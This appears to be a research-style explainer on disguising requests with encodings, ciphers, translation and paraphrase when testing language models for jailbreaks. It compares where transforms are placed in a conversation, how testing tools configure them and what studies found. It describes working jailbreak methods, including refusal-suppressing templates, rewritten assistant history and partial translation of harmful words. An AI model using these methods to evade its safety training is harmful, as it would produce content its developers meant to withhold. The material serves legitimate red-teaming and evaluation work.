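# Which parts of a conversation to obfuscate when testing language models for jailbreaks

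## What is an obfuscation transform, and where in a conversation can it be applied?

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Developers and outside researchers measure how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks, mostly with programs that send it a long list of harmful requests and count how often it complies. Many of these programs first disguise the requests by writing them in Base64 (a standard way of storing data as letters and digits), a simple cipher, or Swahili, or by rewording them in English.

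An obfuscation transform, or transform for short, is a rule for disguising the original text, or plaintext, so that a reader who knows the rule can recover its meaning. The tester also has to choose a placement, which is the part of the conversation to disguise. This can be one word of the request, the whole message, the earlier messages as well, or the model's answer.

Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injection but are a different problem. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, which is using an attacker's text to override the instructions of an application or its user. For example, making a translation tool write computer code is an injection, even though it doesn't bypass any safety training.

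### How a chat model receives a conversation

A chat model takes in a sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, and continues it. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running models, each message starts as a role and some content. The system role holds the developer's instructions for how the model should act, the user role holds what the person writes, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. Software joins the messages into a single sequence and inserts control tokens that show where each message begins and which role it belongs to. For many models, it also adds a final marker that opens an assistant message. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

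Hugging Face calls this formatting a chat template, but jailbreak testers use "template" to mean the instructions around a transformed request that tell the model how to read it or how to answer.

The markers differ between models, even those built on the same base, and so do the available roles. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a system message asking for safe answers, but ran Gemma-2-9B-it without one because its format has no system role. Any comparison of vulnerability between Gemma and the other two therefore also compares running with and without a system message.

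Roles also carry different authority. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create a conversation*, system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's, and assistant messages are presumed to be the model's earlier output. That presumption can be false, because a caller can sometimes write those messages. Anthropic's programming interface keeps no memory between calls by default, so the caller sends the full history each time and, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, may write the earlier assistant messages too. A tester with this access can change every message in the history, whereas someone using an ordinary chat window controls only the user turns.

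### From a request to a score

An automated test begins with a list of harmful requests. For each one, a program applies the transform, adds the template, sends the result to the target model and collects the answer. If the answer is encoded or in another language, the program usually decodes or translates it. A judge, which may be a model, a classifier or a person, then labels the answer as a refusal, harmful or neither. The attack success rate is the share of requests with a harmful answer. NIST describes a more elaborate setup where a second model writes and revises the attacks. A fixed transform doesn't need a second model, and it changes every request in the same way.

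The method has included a "neither" label from early on. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sorted answers into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, where the answer missed the point or showed that the model had not understood. They labeled the answers by hand because many of the encoded ones contained errors. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a similar scheme (safe, unsafe, invalid) but machine-translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Judges still make mistakes, and transformed answers create more opportunities for error. Some tests also put harmless requests through the same steps. For example, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) pairs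 harmful and harmless versions of the same items, in plaintext and transformed.

### Four families of transform

An encoding, such as Base64, binary or Morse code, replaces characters with other symbols by a fixed public rule. A cipher substitutes or reorders letters by a rule with a setting that the reader must know, such as how many places a Caesar cipher shifts each letter. ROT13 is the Caesar cipher with a shift of 13. A translation puts the text into another human language, and a paraphrase rewords it in the same language. The table applies one of each to a harmless request, "tell me how to cut down a tree".

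| Family | Example | Exactly reversible? | Does the model need instructions to read it? | Does the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | dGVsbCBtZSBob3cgdG8gY3V0IGRvd24gYSB0cmVl | Yes | Sometimes; less for common encodings | No |
| Cipher | gryy zr ubj gb phg qbja n gerr | Yes, with the setting | Usually | No |
| Translation | Dis-moi comment abattre un arbre | No, only approximately | No, if the model knows the language | Slightly, depending on the translator |
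| Paraphrase | Can you explain the steps to fell a tree? | No | No | It can, and the shift is hard to notice |

The ROT13 line and the paraphrase come from Microsoft's *Converters*, part of the documentation for PyRIT, the company's software for automated attacks on models. The same page includes borderline cases. Leetspeak, which writes 4 for A, for example, is easy to read but not strictly reversible, because a 4 may have been a 4 in the original. Another converter keeps only the first letter of each word, turning the request into "t m h t c d a t". Nobody could recover a question about trees from that, so the converter fails the definition of a transform, and a model's failure to answer would not be evidence of caution.

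A transform that changes a request's meaning also changes what the test measures. Wei and colleagues give "pilfer" for "steal" as an example of a synonym swap, but "pilfer" suggests petty theft. If a paraphrase softens a request, the model may be answering a milder question, and counting its answer as a success on the original request would be partly wrong. Deng and colleagues hired native speakers for their translations and had a second group check a sample, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. A program can check a cipher by reversing it.

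Published taxonomies classify transforms differently. Wei and colleagues sort them by whether they alter characters, words or the whole prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) puts low-resource languages, look-alike alphabets and Base64 in one class and paraphrase in another. Grouping low-resource languages with Base64 is awkward for test design, because a request in Swahili is ordinary language, while one in Base64 may need a template before the model can do anything with it.

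Testers can also apply several transforms in sequence, and the order matters. Microsoft's example first has a language model paraphrase the request about the tree, then puts a dash between the letters. In the reverse order, the model would have to paraphrase text whose letters were already separated by dashes.

### Where the transform can go

The table shows a three-message conversation under each placement, with ROT13 as the transform. The user asks which fruit is in season, the assistant replies "Apples", and the user asks how to bake them. The last column shows the answer the tester asks the model to write. The table omits the template and any system message, which always stay in plaintext.

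| Placement | First user message | Assistant's reply | Current user message | Answer asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Which fruit is in season? | Apples. | How do I bake them? | Bake them whole. |
| Part of the request | Which fruit is in season? | Apples. | How do I onxr them? | Bake them whole. |
| Current user turn | Which fruit is in season? | Apples. | Ubj qb V onxr gurz? | Bake them whole. |
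| All user turns | Juvpu sehvg vf va frnfba? | Apples. | Ubj qb V onxr gurz? | Bake them whole. |
| Whole history and current turn | Juvpu sehvg vf va frnfba? | Nccyrf. | Ubj qb V onxr gurz? | Bake them whole. |
| Requested answer only | Which fruit is in season? | Apples. | How do I bake them? | Onxr gurz jubyr. |

A transformed answer can be combined with any of the other placements, so the last row shows only the simplest case. Strictly speaking, the history excludes the current user turn, but the fifth row transforms both because the request would otherwise be readable.

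In this example, when all user turns are in ROT13, the word "Apples" is still in plaintext and reveals the subject to the model and to any filter that reads the conversation. When only the current turn is transformed, the model must decode "them" and then use the plaintext history to work out what "them" refers to. A single-message test avoids these complications because the current turn, all user turns and the whole conversation are the same message.

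The placements also differ in what the attacker must be able to change. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as sending a modified prompt in place of the original, and do not let the attacker alter the system prompt or the message history. Rewriting the assistant's past replies falls outside that definition. The attacker would need an interface that allows this, like Anthropic's, or a conversation in which the model has already been replying in code.

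### Three different things called "transforming the response"

A tester who reports having transformed the response may mean any of three operations, and they act at different points in the test.

One way to obfuscate the answer is to ask the model to write it in code. The template contains this request, and the target model does the encoding. This changes both the tokens the model generates and the text passed to an output filter (a separate classifier that reads only the answer). The model must also be able to write the code, which can be harder than reading it.

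A tester can also rewrite the assistant's past replies in the history, as in the fifth row of the table. The tester's program obfuscates them before the model starts, so they are part of the input, and the new answer may still come out in plain English. Prefilling is a separate technique in which the caller writes the opening words of the new answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models, but callers can still write past assistant messages for newer ones.

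Finally, the program can decode the target model's finished answer for the judge. The target model doesn't see the decoded text unless the program adds it to the history for a later turn. PyRIT's "response converters" do this decoding. In Microsoft's example, a request converter translates "What is the capital of France?" into French, the target model answers in French, and a response converter translates the answer into English.

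The model in that example answered in French because the question was in French, even though nothing told it to. Translating a request can therefore transform the answer too, without the tester choosing it. Models differ in this, and Deng and colleagues found that Llama2-chat preferred to reply in English. A tester who wants to change only the request has to specify the language of the answer.

### The first explanation of why transforms work

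Most later work starts from an explanation that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. Developers first train a model on a huge, varied body of text (pretraining), then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to refuse harmful requests (safety training). Pretraining gives the model some abilities that safety training doesn't cover. For example, a large model probably learns from web text to follow instructions written in Base64, but safety training is unlikely to include Base64 requests. The model then answers harmful requests in Base64 because it hasn't learned to refuse them in that format.

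On this account, a transform works only if the model understands the disguised text and its safety training does not cover such text. Results on 32 harmful prompts fit this idea. With request and answer both in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 prompts and no unclear responses, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer and 29 unclear ones. GPT-4 could not read ROT13 reliably, and 20 of its 32 responses with that cipher were unclear. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would develop new weaknesses as they learned to read more codes, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

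The same experiment includes an early comparison of placements. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to one prompt in plaintext, three with only the request in Base64, two with only the answer in Base64, and 11 with both. For Claude v1.3 the counts were zero, zero, one and 12. The increase from encoding both is far too large to be noise. Wei and colleagues also concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but these counts only weakly support that. The difference is one prompt on GPT-4, and one prompt in the opposite direction on Claude.

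Templates have their own effects. When Wei and colleagues added instructions to begin with agreement and avoid the usual language of refusal, the counts for Base64 rose from 11 to 18 on GPT-4 and from 12 to 21 on Claude. They attribute this kind of gain to a second weakness, competing objectives, in which the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse. If a test changes the transform and the template together, their effects can't be separated.

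Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for mismatched generalization was indirect because they could not inspect the training of proprietary models. The attack success rate also does not show what went wrong inside the model. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) distinguishes refusal failure, in which the model recognizes the harm and answers anyway, from semantic evasion, in which the harmful intent never appears in a form that triggers a refusal. A transform may also succeed only because it gets past a separate filter. Damianakis and Psounis point out that detectors often classify only plain English, while the model behind them can read much more.

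In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues extended the general idea to translated and multi-turn versions of the same request. Long, Peng and colleagues found in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* that safety training still often fails outside the linguistic formats it covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the idea by combining techniques that models resist individually.

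An early, larger-scale test of this explanation used translation. Deng and colleagues had 315 harmful English prompts translated into nine languages and sent them to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4 as single messages with no jailbreak template. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text used for pretraining. If safety training covers mainly English, unsafe answers should be more common in languages with a smaller share, and they were.

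| Language of the request | ChatGPT, unsafe answers | GPT-4, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

These results are for 2023 models, and single-turn translation has become less successful since. The unsafe rates also depended heavily on the study design. In a pilot with 15 prompts and 30 languages, the average unsafe rate for low-resource languages was about 55%. Translation quality explains little of the difference between the pilot and the larger prompt set, since ChatGPT's average unsafe rate on the larger set was 11.15% with machine translation and 10.19% with human translation. The pilot's wider choice of languages and its prompts, which were written to get past safety mechanisms,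 are more likely causes. The rates also rise, to 44.76% for ChatGPT and 27.30% for GPT-4, if a prompt counts as a success when it works in any of the nine languages.

Deng and colleagues then put a well-known English jailbreak template in front of the requests. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 72.06% of the time when the request was also in English, and 80.92% when the request was translated. Translating the template as well lowered the rate to 58.66%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They attribute this to the model no longer fully understanding the template's instructions. A tester who had tried only the fully translated version would have concluded that translation made ChatGPT safer.

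## What do existing testing tools transform?

Many testers apply transforms with an existing tool, and the tool's settings determine which parts of the conversation are transformed. This varies between tools and between versions of Microsoft's PyRIT, so readers who see "we used ROT13" in a results table can't tell which messages the target model received in ROT13.

According to *PyRIT Assess*, a profile of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake, PyRIT 1.0.0 came out on July 24, 2026, with a new architecture for converters and targets, and version 1.1.0 followed on September 4. By early December, Microsoft's download page, *PyRIT*, listed version 1.2.1. The settings below come from documentation of version 0.14.0 and the mid-2026 development version, except where the text names an older one, so anyone running a 1.x version should check them again.

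### Requests and responses in PyRIT

PyRIT calls its transforms converters. An attack has none by default, so requests are sent in plaintext unless the tester adds one. According to Microsoft's *Attack Configuration*, request converters apply to every prompt in the attack and response converters to every response. The tester sets the two separately, so encoding the requests doesn't make PyRIT decode the responses. In an adaptive attack, where a second model reads the target's last response before writing the next prompt, a missing decoder can affect later prompts as well as the score.

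Microsoft's PyRIT example encodes a short request in Base64 and sends the target only the encoded string, without explaining that it is Base64 or how to answer it. A separate converter can wrap encoded text in a request to decode it. According to Microsoft's documentation, this converter picks its wording at random unless the tester supplies a template, so prompts in the same run can carry different instructions. The converter must come after the encoder, or PyRIT would encode the instructions along with the request.

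Some converters have a template built in. PyRIT's converter for Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, has an option that appends a plaintext description of the cipher, an encoded example and an instruction to communicate only in the cipher. Turning it on both adds a template and asks the model to answer in the cipher. The option is off by default, and two testers who both report using the Atbash converter may have run quite different tests if only one of them turned it on.

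### Conversations supplied in advance

PyRIT can also start an attack from a conversation that the tester supplies, made up of user and assistant messages that come before the first live request. Microsoft has documented three ways to convert this history.

Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_normalizer.prompt_normalizer*, from an older version of PyRIT, applies the tester's converters to every message when it loads the conversation history, without checking the message's role. A ROT13 converter would therefore encode both the user's questions and the assistant's replies, unless the tester turned off conversion for the whole history.

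The interface in Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.ConversationManager*, also from before version 0.14.0, applies request converters to the supplied user messages and response converters to the supplied assistant messages. This can encode plaintext by mistake, because testers also use response converters to decode the target's live answers. For example, a tester who expects answers in ROT13 would add ROT13 as a response converter, since applying it twice restores the original text. If the attack applies the same converter to supplied assistant messages in plaintext, it will disguise them.

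In PyRIT 0.14.0, the tester uses a single list to choose which roles in the supplied conversation the request converters apply to, according to Microsoft's *pyrit executor attack*. That entry doesn't state a default, so it is safest to set the roles explicitly.

For targets that accept only a single text rather than a list of messages, PyRIT can join the history into the first message and label each line "user" or "assistant". The model then receives its supposed earlier replies as part of a user message, without the control tokens that normally mark an assistant turn. One configuration in version 0.14.0 stops with an error instead, but Microsoft announced that from version 0.16.0 PyRIT would always join the history.

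Microsoft's sample output for this case shows why testers should check the final text. The example supplies a system message, a user question, an assistant reply and a new request to explain how soap forms, but the printed message contains only the earlier question and reply. The printout doesn't show whether PyRIT dropped the system message and the new request or handled them separately. In live audio attacks, PyRIT is documented as saving the supplied history in its records but passing only the system message to the model, so a log of such a test would include earlier turns that the model never received.

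The supplied replies may also come from a model other than the one being tested. Microsoft's *Simulated Conversations* describes saving time by having one model play both attacker and target, then replaying the conversation to other models. In its example, the model playing the attacker produces a refusal, which becomes the first user message. The three supplied turns count toward a limit of five, leaving two live turns. If the converters applied only to live requests, they would disguise two of the five user messages.

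In the older source code, PyRIT converts each live reply before saving it to the conversation record, which also keeps the original text. A tester running several turns should also check which version PyRIT sends back to the target as history.

### Transforming part of a message

A message in PyRIT can have several pieces, such as a text and an image. Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_normalizer.PromptConverterConfiguration* describes how to limit a converter to certain pieces by their position or type. By default, the converter applies to all pieces.

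The position refers to a piece within a message, counting from zero. A tester who enters 1 to transform the second turn instead selects the second piece of every message. In the older source code, PyRIT would then send any message with only one piece in plaintext, without reporting an error.

To convert only part of a text, the tester can mark a span. The default marks in Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_normalizer.PromptNormalizer* are ⟪ and ⟫. With ROT13, "How do I ⟪bake⟫ them?" becomes "How do I onxr them?" Without marks, the converter changes the whole text. PyRIT 0.14.0 also has a separate converter for selected text, and some converters can work on chosen words, although they select every word by default.

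### One conversation, two configurations

The table shows a harmless conversation with three user turns under two PyRIT configurations. The tester supplies the first four messages, and PyRIT sends the last one as the live request. Both configurations use ROT13 as the request converter and add no template. They differ only in the list of roles for the supplied messages.

| Message | Plaintext | Sent when the list has only "user" | Sent when the list has "user" and "assistant" |
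|---|---|---|---|
| User, turn 1 | Which bread needs no yeast? | Juvpu oernq arrqf ab lrnfg? | Juvpu oernq arrqf ab lrnfg? |
| Assistant, turn 1 | Soda bread. | Soda bread. | Fbqn oernq. |
| User, turn 2 | What makes it rise? | Jung znxrf vg evfr? | Jung znxrf vg evfr? |
| Assistant, turn 2 | Baking soda. | Baking soda. | Onxvat fbqn. |
| User, turn 3 | How long do I bake it? | Ubj ybat qb V onxr vg? | Ubj ybat qb V onxr vg? |

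Both runs could appear in a results table as "PyRIT, ROT13". In the first, the assistant's replies still reveal the subject, while the second has no readable text. The histories also set different examples for the model, since its supposed past replies are in English in the first and in ROT13 in the second. Neither configuration specifies how the model should write its next answer.

A tester using the older source code would have sent the last column by default. With the separate converters for user and assistant messages, a tester who added ROT13 to decode the answers could send it by accident.

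### Buffs and translation in garak

NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak uses probes to send prompts to the target and detectors to check the answers. A buff changes a probe's prompts before they reach the target. For example, garak's reference documentation describes a low-resource language buff that translates prompts with DeepL, a commercial translation service.

A buff can work in two steps. The first, "transform", takes an attempt (garak's record of a prompt and its answers) and produces one or more altered attempts. The second, "untransform", can reverse the change after the target answers and before a detector runs on the result. Only buffs that have to process the answer need this second step, so garak may not decode or translate the answer when a buff is used.

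Garak's *Translation Support* also describes a general translation feature. The tester names the target's language, and garak translates the probes' text and the keywords and triggers that detectors look for. A detector can then search a French answer for French keywords, for example, without anyone translating the answer into English. This works only if the translated keywords match the words the target uses.

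Detectors that run a Hugging Face model instead need garak to translate the answers back into English, because most of those models take English input. The tester must configure a translator in each direction for a run to proceed, even if the chosen detector uses only keywords.

All the sample commands for this feature run garak's encoding probes and set a target language. These tests combine translation with encoding, and the documentation doesn't specify which comes first.

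### Histories in Promptfoo and random encoding in LangWatch

Promptfoo is a general tool for evaluating prompts. Its conversation feature has no built-in transform, so the tester chooses which messages to obfuscate. According to Promptfoo's *Chat conversations / threads*, a tester can write out the whole message list, including the assistant's past replies. The tester can therefore obfuscate the history by entering those messages already encoded.

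Promptfoo can also build the history from the target's live replies. A built-in variable holds the earlier inputs and outputs, and the tester's prompt file inserts them into the next request. Another option saves a reply and can run a function on it first. In Promptfoo's example, the model names a favorite fruit, the function keeps only the first word, and the next question includes that word. A tester could also use the function to encode a reply before returning it to the model.

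The prompt file also determines how much of the history the prompt includes. One of Promptfoo's examples puts the conversation into a single user message, with the model's past replies but not the questions that led to them. In that setup, transforming "the whole history" would leave out every earlier user turn.

LangWatch, another testing tool, can randomly choose which turns to encode. Its *Interface RedTeamAgentConfig* lists a setting, zero by default, for the probability of applying a randomly chosen encoding on each turn. If a tester sets it to 0.5 for a three-turn attack, there are eight possible patterns of plain and encoded turns, all equally likely if the draws are independent. The attack success rate then averages over these patterns and several encodings. To separate the results by pattern and encoding, the tester needs a record of which encoding, if any, was applied on each turn.

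### The tools compared

The table covers only the features described above. "Unknown" means the documentation for those features doesn't cover the point. Testers can settle most of these cases by logging the exact text that the target and the scorer receive. PyRIT's printed results help by showing the original and converted versions of a message side by side.

| Tool and version | Current user turn | Earlier user turns | Assistant turns | Requested answer | Decoding before scoring |
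|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's PyRIT, 0.14.0 and mid-2026 development version | Plaintext by default; transformed once the tester adds a request converter | Live turns transformed when sent; supplied turns depend on the role list, default unknown | Supplied turns depend on the role list, default unknown; version of live replies returned to the target unknown | Unchanged by default; some converters can add instructions to answer in code | Only with a response converter |
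| garak, version and date unknown | Transformed by a buff or the translation feature | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the buff; the translation feature can translate answers or detector keywords |
| Promptfoo conversation feature, version and date unknown | Sent as the tester writes it | Sent as the tester writes them | Written by the tester or taken from live replies, which a function can alter | Set by the tester's prompt | Unknown |
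| LangWatch red-team agent, version and date unknown | Plaintext by default; random encoding at a chosen probability | Same setting applies on each turn | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

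## Does it matter which part of a request is transformed?

PyRIT's span marks let a tester transform a few words of a request and leave the rest readable. Most published tests transform the whole request, so they can't show whether the choice of words matters. The most direct evidence comes from translation. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into an instruction and the harmful content that followed it, then translated either part or both. On three of four models, translating the harmful content led to fewer refusals than translating the instruction, in at least one language. Most of the differences were small, and the harmful content was also the longer part.

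### Nine versions of one request

Each request has two parts: what the user wants the assistant to produce, such as "write a guide", and what that product should be about. Zhou and colleagues call these the request slot and the operation slot. Here, "instruction" means the first part, because "request" also means the whole message, and "operation" means the second.

The words around the two parts, called the frame, stayed in English throughout. If the frame had followed the instruction's language, translating the instruction would also have changed most of the sentence's grammar. Each part could be in English, Spanish or Chinese, which gives nine configurations. The grid shows all nine for a harmless request, with "that helps people" as the frame.

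| | Operation in English | Operation in Spanish | Operation in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | Write a guide that helps people prune apple trees | Write a guide that helps people podar manzanos | Write a guide that helps people 修剪苹果树 |
| Instruction in Spanish | Escribe una guía that helps people prune apple trees | Escribe una guía that helps people podar manzanos | Escribe una guía that helps people 修剪苹果树 |
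| Instruction in Chinese | 写一份指南 that helps people prune apple trees | 写一份指南 that helps people podar manzanos | 写一份指南 that helps people 修剪苹果树 |

The main comparison pairs configurations with the same translated-span count, which is the number of separate stretches of text that a translation replaces. For Spanish, one configuration has a Spanish instruction and an English operation, and the other has an English instruction and a Spanish operation. Zhou and colleagues define the component swap as the first configuration's refusal rate minus the second's. A positive swap means that the model refused less often with the Spanish operation than with the Spanish instruction.

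A program translated each part separately with Google's translation service and put the result back into the English frame. Each model answered each prompt once, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. An earlier limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off 10% of one model's answers, and the share cut off varied by 6.8 percentage points between configurations, which was enough to distort a comparison.

Two judge models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, labeled every answer separately for refusal and for unsafe compliance (giving useful harmful content). Zhou and colleagues made refusal the main outcome because judges had agreed on it more often in a pilot. Two people later labeled 185 of the answers. Claude, the main judge, matched the final human labels for refusal on 182 answers and for unsafe compliance on 178.

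### The effect on refusals

The table gives the swaps in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses. All four models received the same 190 harmful requests, though a few empty answers slightly reduced Gemini's totals.

| Model | Refusal rate, all in English | Spanish swap | Chinese swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | 5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
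| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | 1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | 13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

Gemini and DeepSeek were the planned part of the experiment. Three of their four swaps show a difference of about 5.3 points, with intervals that exclude zero, but none of them remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

In the Spanish test, Gemini refused one version of a request but not the other for only 14 requests. In 12 of these it refused only the version with the Spanish instruction, and in two it refused only the version with the Spanish operation. If the choice of part made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one refused, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013). That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if it were the only test.

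Zhou and colleagues had planned six tests, though: each model's Spanish swap, its Chinese swap, and the difference between the two. With six independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. They used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five, and so on, and raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. The difference between DeepSeek's two languages had the smallest p-value and remained significant after correction. The next smallest p-value was 0.013, which became 0.065 when multiplied by five. All three positive swaps ended up at 0.065, above the 0.05 threshold.

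This result narrowly failed the correction, and the outcome depends on the judge. With the second judge's labels, both Spanish swaps passed, at 0.017 and 0.025. But the three similar results aren't independent confirmations, because they come from the same set of requests and two come from the same model.

Swapping which part is in Spanish has a much larger effect on Mistral. The model refused only the version with the Spanish instruction for 28 requests, and only the version with the Spanish operation for two. The difference is 13.7 points, or 12.1 using the second judge's labels. It is unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.00001 after correction for all twelve tests on the four models.

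The result is still exploratory, because Zhou and colleagues added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the results for the first two models. They also reused the same 190 requests, so the extension doesn't test whether the pattern holds for other requests. A test planned in advance with new requests could confirm it.

GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every configuration. Its near-zero results for the swaps could mean that the choice of part to transform doesn't affect the model, or that it refuses these requests too consistently for any effect to show.

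### The effect on harmful answers

In this experiment, harmful answers mostly increased as refusals fell, though that doesn't always happen. The table gives the share of answers that the main judge labeled as unsafe compliance when the translated parts were in Spanish.

| Model | Neither part in Spanish | Instruction only | Operation only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
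| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% |

On Gemini and Mistral, translating only the instruction from English into Spanish barely changed the rate, while translating only the operation raised it about as much as translating both. A tester who had translated only the instruction would have concluded that Spanish makes almost no difference.

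The pattern was different in Chinese. Mistral's rate rose from 11.1% to 18.9% with only the instruction in Chinese and to 19.5% with only the operation, so translating either part alone produced most of the effect. DeepSeek's rate was 3.7% whichever part was in Chinese. A rule based on the Spanish results, such as "always transform the operation", would not hold even for another language on the same model.

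Misunderstanding explains little of the difference on Gemini. In a separate step, Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini to state the content of both parts, and it succeeded for 70.4% of the prompts. Among requests that it understood in both versions, swapping which part was translated changed the refusal rate by 4.6 percentage points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. They didn't run this check on the other models.

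### Position or quantity?

The operation is usually longer than the instruction. In the 190 analyzed requests, the Chinese translations averaged 14.3 characters for operations and 6.1 for instructions. Both versions in a swap have one translated span, but the version with the translated operation contains, on average, more than twice as much Chinese. The model may refuse that version less often because the harmful words are in Chinese or because more of the message is in Chinese.

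Another set of comparisons in the experiment also can't separate the effect of which part is translated from the effect of how much is translated, because each comparison adds a translated part instead of swapping one for another. Averaged over the configurations, translating the operation lowered refusals on Gemini by 8.3 points for Chinese and 6.7 for Spanish, and on DeepSeek by 6.3 points for Spanish. All three drops remain significant after correcting for 46 tests. Translating the instruction had no detectable effect, with estimated drops of 1.1 to 2.3 points. These are the firmest results on the two planned models.

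*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar question in content moderation. The researchers disguised Chinese posts by splitting characters into their components or replacing pieces with lookalikes from other scripts. They changed only the words that decide whether a post is harmful, only the background, or both, and asked 12 models to label the posts. They chose posts with similar numbers of replaceable characters in the two parts. In the larger set of 980 posts, the background had slightly more substitutions (3,501 against 3,395).

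Disguising the decisive words still caused more errors than disguising the background. The models kept 77.3% of the labels they had got right on the original posts when the decisive words were disguised, 81.6% when only the background was, and 68.3% when both were. Position therefore matters even when similar amounts of text are changed, and changing more text adds to the effect. But these models were labeling other people's posts, and a model deciding whether to follow a harmful request might respond differently. The experiment supports a position effect in the translation results but doesn't confirm it.

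### How unequal span counts can mislead

Zhou and colleagues began matching the number of translated spans after a pilot in which the counts often differed. Some requests end in a qualifier, such as "in winter" in "Write a guide that helps people prune apple trees in winter". In the pilot, they translated the qualifier whenever they translated the operation, so translating the operation changed two spans in such a request, while translating the instruction changed one.

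In the pilot, Gemini's unsafe-compliance rate was 13.2 percentage points higher when the operation was translated than when the instruction was translated, across 53 harmful requests where the two versions had different numbers of translated phrases. Across 38 requests where the numbers were equal, the rates were the same. A tester who saw only the first group could mistake the effect of translating an extra phrase for an effect of the operation's harmful meaning.

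The pilot doesn't prove that the extra phrase caused the difference. The two groups contained different requests, and refusals showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 7.5 points where the counts were unequal and 13.2 where they were equal. The unsafe-compliance result also depended on a scoring rule that counted a request as unsafe if either of two answers was unsafe. When only the first answer was scored, the gaps were 5.7 and 7.9 points.

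In the main experiment, qualifiers stayed in English. This equalized the counts but left some of the content in English for 28 of the 190 requests, even when the operation was in another language.

### Which requests remained

The 190 requests remained from a sample of 300 from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. Three language models marked where the instruction and operation began and ended, and at least two agreed on both parts for 245 requests. Automatic checks then removed versions that had lost the original intent or made no sense as a sentence. The comparison needs matched versions, so a request was dropped if any of its versions failed.

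These checks removed some kinds of request almost entirely. They removed all 45 requests about copyright in the sample and 17 of the 20 about chemical or biological harm.

These failures came mainly from the judge model, not from bad translations. The judge returned no verdict on many versions of the chemical and biological requests, and the program treated a missing verdict as a failure. For copyright, it marked 24 requests as having lost their intent even in the all-English version, which was identical to the original. The results therefore provide no evidence about copyright and almost none about chemical and biological requests, which many safety tests treat as a priority.

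For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran the same steps on harmless requests from XSTest, a collection designed to reveal unnecessary refusals, but only 50 requests remained. The effects of the swaps ranged from −8.0 to 6.0 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. With 50 requests, 5.3 points is fewer than three requests, so an effect as large as Gemini's could easily go unnoticed. It remains unclear whether translating the operation makes models less cautious about harmful requests in particular or less likely to refuse in general.

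### Other mixed-language tests

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested code-switching (mixing languages within a message) in 18 languages. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless version that differed in one stretch of words, then translated only that stretch. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 82% in Yoruba and 85% in Zulu, compared with 100% and 97% when they translated the whole request. On Aya-Expanse-8B, partial translation did better, reaching 62% in both languages, while whole translation averaged about 35% across the five languages with the least training data.

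Translating a few harmful words can therefore be enough, at least on small models. But Ifebi and colleagues never translated the shared words while leaving the harmful ones in English, so they couldn't test whether the harmful words mattered more. After excluding answers that were very short, garbled or in an unexpected language, they also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so a fluent answer to a misunderstood request would count.

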